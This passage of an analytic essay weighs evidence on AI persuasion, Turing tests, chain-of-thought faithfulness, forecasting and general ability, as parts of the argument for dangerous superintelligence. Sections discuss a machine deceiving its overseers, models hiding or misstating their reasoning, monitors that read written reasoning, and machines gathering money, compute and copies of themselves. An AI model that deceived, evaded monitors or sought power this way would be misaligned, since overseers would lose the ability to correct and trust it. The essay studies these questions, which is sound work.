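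In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, based on these increases rather than the total amounts given.

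These effects faded over the following months. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. A few months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might sustain the effects, but the trial didn't test this.

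A machine that persuades people with a mass of claims doesn't need to know them well, and its claims may not have to be true. In these conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. These findings would be useful to a deceptive machine, but they describe paid volunteers who agreed to chat for about a quarter of an hour. If the AI's advantage comes from writing a lot very quickly, people can remove most of it by refusing to read the messages. To overcome that refusal, the machine would need to know what else might influence them.

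### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". A reader quotes the passage in a comment on the AI Snake Oil website.

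According to a Prospect article on their work, they think AI is good at writing persuasive text. Their claim about persuasion is narrower. It concerns getting people to act against their own interests, which most of the trial results don't test. Someone who changes her mind about a British policy after hearing 37 claims hasn't yet acted at all.

The donation experiment comes closer, because listeners gave away money they could have kept, and the AI persuaded them to give much more than trained fundraisers did. This counts against the prediction if self-interest means money, but by that definition giving a birthday present is also against the giver's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor more plausibly mean acts that people would regret if they understood them, such as handing over a password. Someone who gave 40 pence to a children's charity may have done just what she wanted, and she could have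 lost at most £1.

The human persuaders also worked alone, without the teams or tools that the prediction mentions. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed the persuaders down. Since the AI's lead seems to depend on how much it can write, a team of debaters with prepared arguments might close much of the gap.

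The persuasion half of the prediction still stands, but it looks less safe than it did in 2025. The trials show that trained people are not close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, at least in written conversations about politics and charity. This weakens one possible reason to believe that half of the prediction.

A better test would give participants a larger sum, tell them in advance that they will lose it if they agree to a request, and have AI systems and teams of trained people compete to win their agreement. This would also be closer to step three, since someone guarding a dangerous machine would know that letting it out was against their interests.

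## Language, the Turing test and thought

The AI systems in the persuasion trials could discuss hundreds of political issues in fluent English. For most of the history of AI, many people would have taken that alone as a sign of general intelligence. A conversation can turn to any subject, so a machine that keeps up with one seems to need general knowledge and the ability to reason. With people, we can usually infer thought from speech. If someone says "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", we assume that she knows the law and has applied it to the case. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) observes that we use what people say to learn about their minds, and that we carry this habit over to machines.

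### Turing's game and Bostrom's remark

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game because he did not want the answer to depend on how people use the words. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to identify the person.

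The interrogator can ask about anything. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness declines to write a sonnet, takes 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong, then answers a chess problem. Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was separate from the test, though people often treat it as the pass mark.

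Bostrom made a related claim in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*. He wrote that anyone who created an AI that understood natural language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood either have already created one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be "but a very short step" from doing so. This is a testable prediction that AI won't master language long before it masters the other abilities. It could be true even if language doesn't produce those abilities.

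### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe experiments whose first results they released in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to question a person and an AI in separate, side-by-side chat windows.

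Some of the AI models received only a basic instruction. It told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, and it added some recent news and the rules of the game. Others also received a persona, which told them to act like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI as the human:

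| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators judge it human at a rate not significantly below 50%, which is what guessing would give. This rule is lenient because a small experiment may fail to detect a real difference. Llama's 45% among undergraduates comes from 108 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5's result is more convincing, since it was significantly above 50% in both groups.

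Strictly speaking, though, a rate of 73% means that people could tell GPT-4.5 from a human, but usually mistook it for the human. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some people would also seem more human than others if two people took the test against each other.

In a later experiment with 205 people from Prolific, every game lasted 15 minutes, and the typical conversation had 22 messages instead of eight. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the same persona as before, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%, against 17% for ELIZA. The five-minute limit in the earlier games was therefore not the reason the models passed. Jones and Bergen suggest that experts, or interrogators rewarded for being right, might still do better.

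*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed the Turing test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The evidence is much weaker because it comes from only 36 games, in which the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That result would be unsurprising even if judges could spot the machine 60% of the time.

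### What passing shows

Command of English can't explain the differences in the table. The persona doubled the rate at which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human, but the model had the same grammar and general knowledge without it. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which mostly matches keywords and turns people's statements into questions. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

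Interrogators also rarely tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so Turing's imaginary witness, which added slowly and got the sum wrong, might have done well.

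Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. They deny that simple tricks could account for the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This reply is not very strong, because an interrogator who judges by slang and typos may choose a machine told to use them over a real person who writes carefully. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have equalled the model if told to play the same character.

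UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's view that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. This matters for step three, because a machine that deceived its overseers without help would have to choose its own disguise. The experiments show that models can keep up a disguise for 15 minutes once somebody has written it. GPT-5 was tested only with a written persona, so the experiments don't show whether newer models still need that help.

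### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues divide command of language into two parts. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It includes knowing that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are", not "is", and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is good English although "a days" is not. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding people. A model that writes "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." has produced two grammatical sentences but failed to keep track of the situation.

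On this view, it is a fallacy to infer that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. Mahowald and colleagues found plenty of evidence for this view in the models of the time. GPT-2 could write grammatical English in 2019, while the much later GPT-4 still made mistakes when calculating with large numbers.

Bostrom's remark is false if understanding language means formal competence, because GPT-2 had most of that competence and was nowhere near general ability. If understanding language means full functional competence, the remark is almost true by definition, because a machine that could use language as well as an adult in every situation would already have to reason well, know a great deal and understand people.

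A more interesting version lies between these two. Suppose that a model understands language well enough once it can answer ordinary questions about a text and follow ordinary instructions, and that GPT-4 reached this level in 2023. AI could not yet do everything else that people can do. It did not do well on the ARC-AGI-3 games until the second half of 2026, and in July 2026 its open-ended research still did not satisfy experts. Bostrom could fairly reply that a few years is very short compared with the decades of work before them. This reply looks much better now than it did in 2023, but it is right only if the remaining abilities also arrive soon.

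If language models do have these abilities, they may have acquired them through language, rather than language being a sign that they already had them. Mahowald and colleagues note that text contains a vast amount of information about the world, so a model could in principle acquire much of functional competence from it. They doubted that next-word prediction would be enough, and expected progress to come from specialised training or from joining language models to separate components for reasoning. Specialised training seems to have mattered a great deal since then. It is less clear whether models also need separate components, as the brain seems to.

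### Thought without language

The best evidence that people can think without language comes from people with brain damage. Global aphasia, usually the result of a stroke, leaves people unable to understand or produce more than a few words. Yet Mahowald and colleagues report that people with severe aphasia can play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and cope with complicated social situations. People with semantic dementia have roughly the opposite problem, in that they can still speak but may no longer know, for example, that pumpkins are usually orange.

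Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, cite evidence of this kind as a double dissociation, meaning that either language or thought can fail while the other survives. They conclude that modern humans use language to communicate rather than to think. Brain scans support this conclusion, because the areas that respond to sentences do not respond when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code.

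Scans alone can mislead, however, because a brain area can be active during a task that doesn't depend on it. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, healthy people's language areas were active while they judged from drawings whether an event was plausible. Two people with global aphasia did nearly as well on the task, even though neither could name a single picture aloud and one could write the names of only two out of 60.

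There is some evidence on the other side. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with worse aphasia also tend to do worse on complex reasoning tasks, including Raven's Matrices, in which people have to find the missing piece of a pattern. This could be because a larger stroke damages more of the brain, including areas that have nothing to do with language. It could also be because people talk themselves through hard puzzles and struggle when they can't. One person with severe aphasia who plays good chess is enough to show that chess doesn't require language, but not that language never helps.

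Most people with aphasia had decades of language before their stroke. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that language and thought may develop together even if the adult brain handles them in different places. For example, children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late. The philosopher Guy Dove, quoted in The New York Times (2024), suggests that when we think about democracy, we might rehearse conversations about it.

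These are good reasons to believe that language improves human thinking, but they don't support inferring a machine's intelligence from its fluency. That inference requires good language to guarantee good thought, and semantic dementia is a counterexample even in people.

### Machines that reason in text

The evidence from patients may not apply to language models. Someone with aphasia can reason with parts of the brain that don't process language, but a language model has learned most of what it knows from text. The leading models also write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. They might therefore use language to think as well as to communicate.

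Writing helps because a typical language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. To answer 47 × 86 immediately, it has to finish the whole calculation within that limit. If it first writes that 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, it can read these results back and only has to add them to get 4,042. The gains can be large. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did much better in the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

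However, the steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean how well a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer, and reports that faithfulness is often poor. Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as that a professor thinks the answer is C. A model may then switch to C and give several reasons for it without mentioning the professor. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies, from 2023 and 2025, that found this behaviour, and a 2026 finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

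These results mostly count against reading the text as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. They are weaker evidence that the text doesn't help produce the answer, because whether it helps depends on how hard the problem is. A model that can name the capital of France immediately can write anything beforehand and still answer "Paris". When a model can't reach the answer without intermediate steps, those steps are part of the computation, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025 that found reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases.

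Some researchers locate the reasoning inside the model instead. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) takes this position in its title, and *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats the text as an expression of internal processes, one that may omit or distort what influenced the answer. The text can still be useful, just as a person doing long division may need paper even though much of the thinking happens in her head. The text also doesn't have to be ordinary language, as GPT-6 Astra's algebraic shorthand in the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests.

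So language models are not a clear case of thinking in language, but some of their harder reasoning does seem to depend on writing things down. This gives people an advantage in step three. If a machine can make a complicated plan only by writing it out, people can use another model to check the text for signs of misbehaviour. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* reports that models have difficulty hiding this kind of reasoning from such a monitor. The advantage is smaller for simple deceptions, which a model may be able to plan without writing, and it will shrink if more capable models can do more of their planning without writing.

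## Forecasting and how far ahead the future can be predicted

A language model learns to write by predicting text, and one influential definition makes prediction half of intelligence. But "prediction" can mean at least three things:

- Predicting the next word in a text. Somebody has already written the text, so the right answer exists.
- Predicting the next observation, or the result of an action. A driver expects a certain street sign around the corner, and an engineer expects a program to run faster if she changes one line.
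- Predicting events in the world months ahead, such as whether a government will fall by June.

Only the third kind of prediction is forecasting in the usual sense. Someone can be good at one kind and bad at another. A tennis player knows where a serve will land before it crosses the net, but may have no idea who will win the next election.

### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence as the work of prediction and steering, where steering means acting to bring about a chosen outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement on the book's website, explains that anything that does this work counts as intelligent, whatever its internal structure. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate, although neither works much like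 the other or like a brain.

Good predictors with the same information tend to agree, because all predictions are judged by whether they come true. No shared standard like this determines which goals to steer toward, so two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. This separation of skill from goals is close to the orthogonality thesis.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the colour of the sky, the next word on a webpage and the next street sign as examples of things to predict, and say that one scoring rule can grade them all. That is correct, but it doesn't follow that a system that is good at one is good at the others. The same stopwatch can time a sprinter and a swimmer. Each step of the argument for dangerous superintelligence needs a different kind of prediction:

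| Step | What the machine has to predict |
|---|---|
| 1. AI surpasses people | Depends on the test; language models train mainly on the next word |
| 2. It designs better AI | The result of an action, such as changing a training method |
| 3. It outmanoeuvres people | The results of its actions, and events months ahead |
| 4. Its goals may be harmful | Nothing, because this step concerns where it steers |

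The definition covers all of these, so Yudkowsky and Soares do not equivocate by using it. MIRI, the research institute where both work, similarly describes superintelligence as surpassing people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. But a machine's skill at predicting text is only indirect evidence that it can do what steps two and three require.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that very good prediction requires steering. To predict how matter behaves, a physicist has to plan experiments, and if she finds halfway through that she needs stronger magnets, she has to change her plan. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the ability to run experiments will improve a weather model's predictions but won't necessarily let it control the weather. The objection is fair, because the physicist's case shows only that prediction can depend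 on steering. Step three needs skill at prediction to produce control, but control also requires some means of acting on the world.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting skill is the Brier score. If $f$ is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

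The rule rewards honesty. If the real chance of rain is 80% each day, a forecaster who always says 0.8 will average 0.16, while one who exaggerates and says 1 will average a worse 0.20. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to score the logarithm of the probability, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur. The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, and it gives the same total whether the forecaster treats "blue sky and dry ground" as one question or as two.

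### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly tests AI systems on new questions about the future. Epoch AI points out that the answers can't be in a model's training data, because nobody knows them yet. Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and more often concern one-off events. ForecastBench compares the AI systems' forecasts with those of members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

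In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models that break a question into smaller ones, search for recent information and produce a forecast. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The institute concluded that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

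The leaderboard adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for always forecasting 50%. On market questions, the superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 in April. By 11 August, Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the data. The superforecasters' score fell although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the scale depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had become harder.

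The 39 superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024 and could not update them afterward. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* therefore complains that AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also says that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure and did not work in teams, although teamwork usually improves their accuracy.

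A larger problem with the market questions is that forecasters see the market's estimate before they answer. Someone who copied it would score about 70.9. Cassi scored 5.7 points more than that, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 more. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market's estimate. Cassi and the superforecasters each did significantly better than it when tested individually, but no entry did after a correction for the number of tests.

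ForecastBench's questions are all yes-or-no, with deadlines from a week to ten years away. Most of those with known answers so far had short deadlines.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared AI systems with professional forecasters more directly. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the best bots answered the same 99 questions about events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. When Metaculus combined each group's forecasts, the bots finished 1.25 points behind the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. Less than a year earlier, the bots had finished 20 points behind.

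The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots led on numeric questions and trailed on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting competition intended mainly for people. Bots can enter but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). On 5 September 2026, a bot won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other bots came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread to at least five people who hadn't been passengers. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He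 beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

With hundreds of entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as skilled. Three of the top five places are harder to explain by luck. But the people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compares such placings to exhibition results.

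AI systems forecast events a few months ahead about as well as very good human forecasters. This is a big change in a short time, but it is still compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people. Much of the bots' strength seems to come from research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week, and that one bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

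### What a strategist would have to forecast

The Cup covers about four months, and many plans take longer. A forecaster at Mantic, one of the startups, thinks people still have an advantage over AI when forecasting years ahead, but nobody has tested this rigorously. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, also described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

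Tournaments also mostly test predictions of what will happen, while a machine used to steer events has to predict what will happen if it acts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

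A correct conditional forecast may not be enough to choose an action that works. Suppose a machine notices that officials who receive gifts usually approve the giver's plans. If people send gifts mainly to officials who already like them, sending one to a hostile official may achieve nothing. The machine has to separate the effect of the gift from the effects of everything that tends to go with it. One method is to forecast the outcome for every combination of the relevant factors, then compare combinations that differ only in the gift. An AI can work through the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors more easily than a person can, but forty such factors have more than a trillion combinations.

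Such forecasts are hard to check because nobody can rerun an election. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. A good result in Freeciv would be better evidence for step three than another win in the Cup, though the effects of governing are easier to predict in a game than in reality.

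Forecasters also have to know which questions to ask. Good Judgment says leading models still struggle to write clear questions on complex topics. A founder of Mantic, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, says the most advanced models can now write their own questions. Both companies sell forecasts, and neither claim comes with a published test.

### Chaos

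MIRI expects AI to pass quickly through the human level at most tasks, as it did in board games and in predicting protein shapes. Forecasting may be different, because some events that people fail to foresee may be impossible to foresee.

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If $e$ is the error at the start, $E$ is the error at which a forecast becomes useless, and errors double every $d$ days, then the forecast is useful for

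$$T = d \log_2 \frac{E}{e} \text{ days}.$$

Suppose that errors double every two days, that we know today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and that a forecast is useless once it is off by 10 degrees. The forecast then lasts about 13 days. Measuring the temperature a thousand times more precisely adds about 20 days, because the error has to double about ten more times before the forecast fails ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$).

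| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of foresight |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 |
| $10^{55}$ times | 365 |

Each thousandfold increase in measurement precision extends the forecast by the same 20 days. Better reasoning can't change this, because even a perfect reasoner with a perfect model has to start from the measurements it has. Real weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days.

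The limit applies only to details of the system. Nobody can predict the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. In human affairs, too, the date of the next American presidential election is easy to predict but the price of oil that day is not. We don't know how close the best forecasters are to the limit on questions like those in the tournaments. If they are very close, AI will improve on them only slightly, however intelligent it becomes.

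### Data and computing power

Benthall argued against Bostrom that, even without chaos, a machine that already reasons correctly needs faster hardware or better data to predict better. He considers prediction part of intelligence in any domain, and he notes that two of Bostrom's superpowers, hacking and social manipulation, depend partly on predicting networks and people. If hardware and data become harder to find as the machine uses up the easy sources, its progress will slow.

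ForecastBench provides some evidence of how much forecasts depend on data. Its organisers ran their own basic models on the same questions with and without the market price. According to Dominus, the models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The models were at a disadvantage because they had no search tools, but the result shows that general knowledge helps little in forecasting without current information.

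It only partly supports Benthall, though. A market price reflects many people's reasoning as well as their information, and a better reasoner might have worked out much of it from public sources. The data a machine needs may also be easy to get, but as Benthall says, that depends on the machine's surroundings. A machine connected to the internet can get data much more easily than one in a sealed room.

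### Barak and Edelman on long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields, including engineering and hacking. But they think greater intelligence brings diminishing returns as strategic plans get longer, because the world is too unpredictable. Sophisticated weather models, for example, beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days but by very little over a few months. For the same reason, Barak and Edelman expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

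Barak and Edelman also object to imagining a contest between machines and unaided people, because people will have their own AI systems for short tasks, such as writing secure software or simulating the results of a decision. The question is then whether an AI that makes its own long-term plans could beat people who have that help. The forecasting startups sell the kind of help Barak and Edelman had in mind. A team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, one of the startups, charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. People overseeing a dangerous machine could buy forecasts of its behaviour, but the machine would still have an advantage if its own forecasts were better.

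Barak and Edelman's evidence about leaders is weaker. They cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests, in which doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But voters and company boards may choose leaders for charm, connections or experience. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest, so intelligence may help leaders more than Barak and Edelman allow.

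Another reason they doubted that AI would master long plans is that such plans are hard to learn. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Since 2022, AI systems have become able to do much longer tasks, at least in software. In software, though, they can easily try again and a computer can check the result, whereas they would have few chances to retry a plan to gain power over people.

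### How a strategist can manage without long forecasts

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI needs to find only one strategy that beats people, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. It is odd to place the burden of proof on them, since the AI would also have to recognise the winning strategy in advance, which is difficult if the strategy's results are unpredictable. But defenders of the reader's argument can point to several ways an AI could succeed without predicting far ahead.

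A strategist may need only a small edge. If better forecasts give a machine a 55% chance of winning each of a series of even bets, its chance of being ahead is about 84% after 101 bets and more than 99.9% after 1,001. One of the developers of the forecasting bot Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. His result isn't typical, since it was the sixth-best return in the market's history. FutureSearch's portfolio had grown by 6% since June.

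A small edge adds up only over many separate bets, each small enough that losing it isn't ruinous. If a plan has ten moves that must all succeed, raising the chance of each from 50% to 55% raises the chance of the whole plan from 0.1% to 0.25%. A machine with a small edge could therefore get rich more easily than it could carry out a secret plot. Money would help with the plot, but it would not make any of the later moves certain.

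Correcting mistakes quickly can also replace foresight. A cyclist stays upright by making constant small adjustments, without predicting the bumps a mile ahead. In the chaotic system above, someone who could push the error back to its starting size every day would keep it from ever growing by more than about 41%, however long the plan. This seems to be the best answer to the argument from chaos, because the time between corrections then matters much more than the length of the plan.

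It works when feedback arrives quickly and mistakes can be undone. AI research often meets both conditions, since an experiment on a small model may take hours and a failure wastes only computing power. They are harder to meet in step three. Courts and elections take months to give feedback, and a machine that people catch deceiving them may not get a chance to adjust. Its opponents can also use AI to correct their own mistakes. A faster machine would have more of an advantage in a cyberattack that lasts minutes than in a dispute that has to wait for a committee to meet.

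Finally, a strategist can make events more predictable. A chess player who gives check may leave her opponent only one legal move, so she can predict his reply without understanding his psychology. A company that can't forecast the price of steel can sign a fixed-price contract or buy the steelworks. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this method well when they say that Stockfish funnels the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent does.

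The method requires power over the people or things in question, so it can't explain how a machine with no power would first get some. Chess doesn't raise this problem because both players start with equal armies. But people may give an AI power themselves by putting it in charge of a company's purchasing or a city's electricity. How predictable the AI could make its surroundings would then depend on what people had let it control and whether they could take back control.

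Unpredictability might make some worrying behaviour more likely. A machine that can't predict the future has a reason to collect things that are useful in most futures, such as money, computing power and spare copies of itself. These are among the convergent instrumental goals that Bostrom describes. People can likewise take precautions that don't depend on guessing the machine's plan. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to produce far more software with mathematical proofs of security, which would also keep out human criminals.

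## Whether the five abilities rise together

The argument for a dangerous superintelligence is much simpler if the five abilities rise together. A machine that became superhuman at AI design would then soon be superhuman at modelling people and forecasting too, so nobody would need a separate argument for each.

Treating the five abilities as one is understandable. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Definitions such as Bostrom's cover virtually all domains at once. Researchers average AI models' scores on many benchmarks into a single number. And a single family of language models, Claude, has played the ARC games, written most of Anthropic's new code and raised more for charity than professional fundraisers. Forecasting bots run on similar language models.

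Evidence that the abilities rise together has to come from how their scores vary. A definition can't show this, and neither can an average, since any two numbers can be averaged, even a man's height and his income.

### What a general factor is

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They then did the same calculation for 591 language models, using twelve tests. The table shows four of these, which ask a model to continue everyday scenes, solve school maths problems, answer more advanced maths questions, and interpret passages about American history.

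| | Everyday scenes | School maths | Advanced maths | History passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| School maths | 0.58 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Advanced maths | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 |
| History passages | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. A single number per model, the best weighted average of its four scores, accounts for about 78% of the variance between models across the tests. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only 25%.

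Factor analysis makes this more precise. It treats each score as the sum of a general part and a part specific to the test:

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a model's score on test $i$, $g$ is the general factor, $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading (how strongly the score depends on $g$), and $e_i$ is everything else that affects the score. If scores are in standard units and the $e_i$ terms are unrelated, tests $i$ and $j$ have a correlation of $\lambda_i \lambda_j$, and the general factor accounts for $\lambda_i^2$ of the variance in test $i$. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.63. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores.

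A general factor summarises a table of correlations, but it doesn't show that a single cause in the brain or the machine produced them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Charles Spearman, who had proposed the general factor in 1904. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated small skills and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 of their 500 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, about as strongly as people's scores on real tests do, even though no general ability exists. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) traces the modern debate to this controversy and finds still little consensus on what intelligence is.

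Forecasting is the only one of the five abilities that ordinary intelligence tests obviously leave out. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, gave its volunteers such tests. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, and Dan Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the ordinary volunteers scored higher than about 70% of the public, and the superforecasters, who were the most accurate volunteers, scored higher than about 80%. So intelligence scores and forecasting skill go together, but the superforecasters' lead on the tests was small, and much of their accuracy must have come from something else. The volunteers were already an able group, though, and looking only at able people tends to hide part of the relationship, just as height seems to matter less in basketball if one looks only at professionals.

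### General factors in language models

Several teams have looked for general factors in AI. Burnell, Hao and colleagues published what they believed was the first such study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). More recent studies include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
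|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of the variance |
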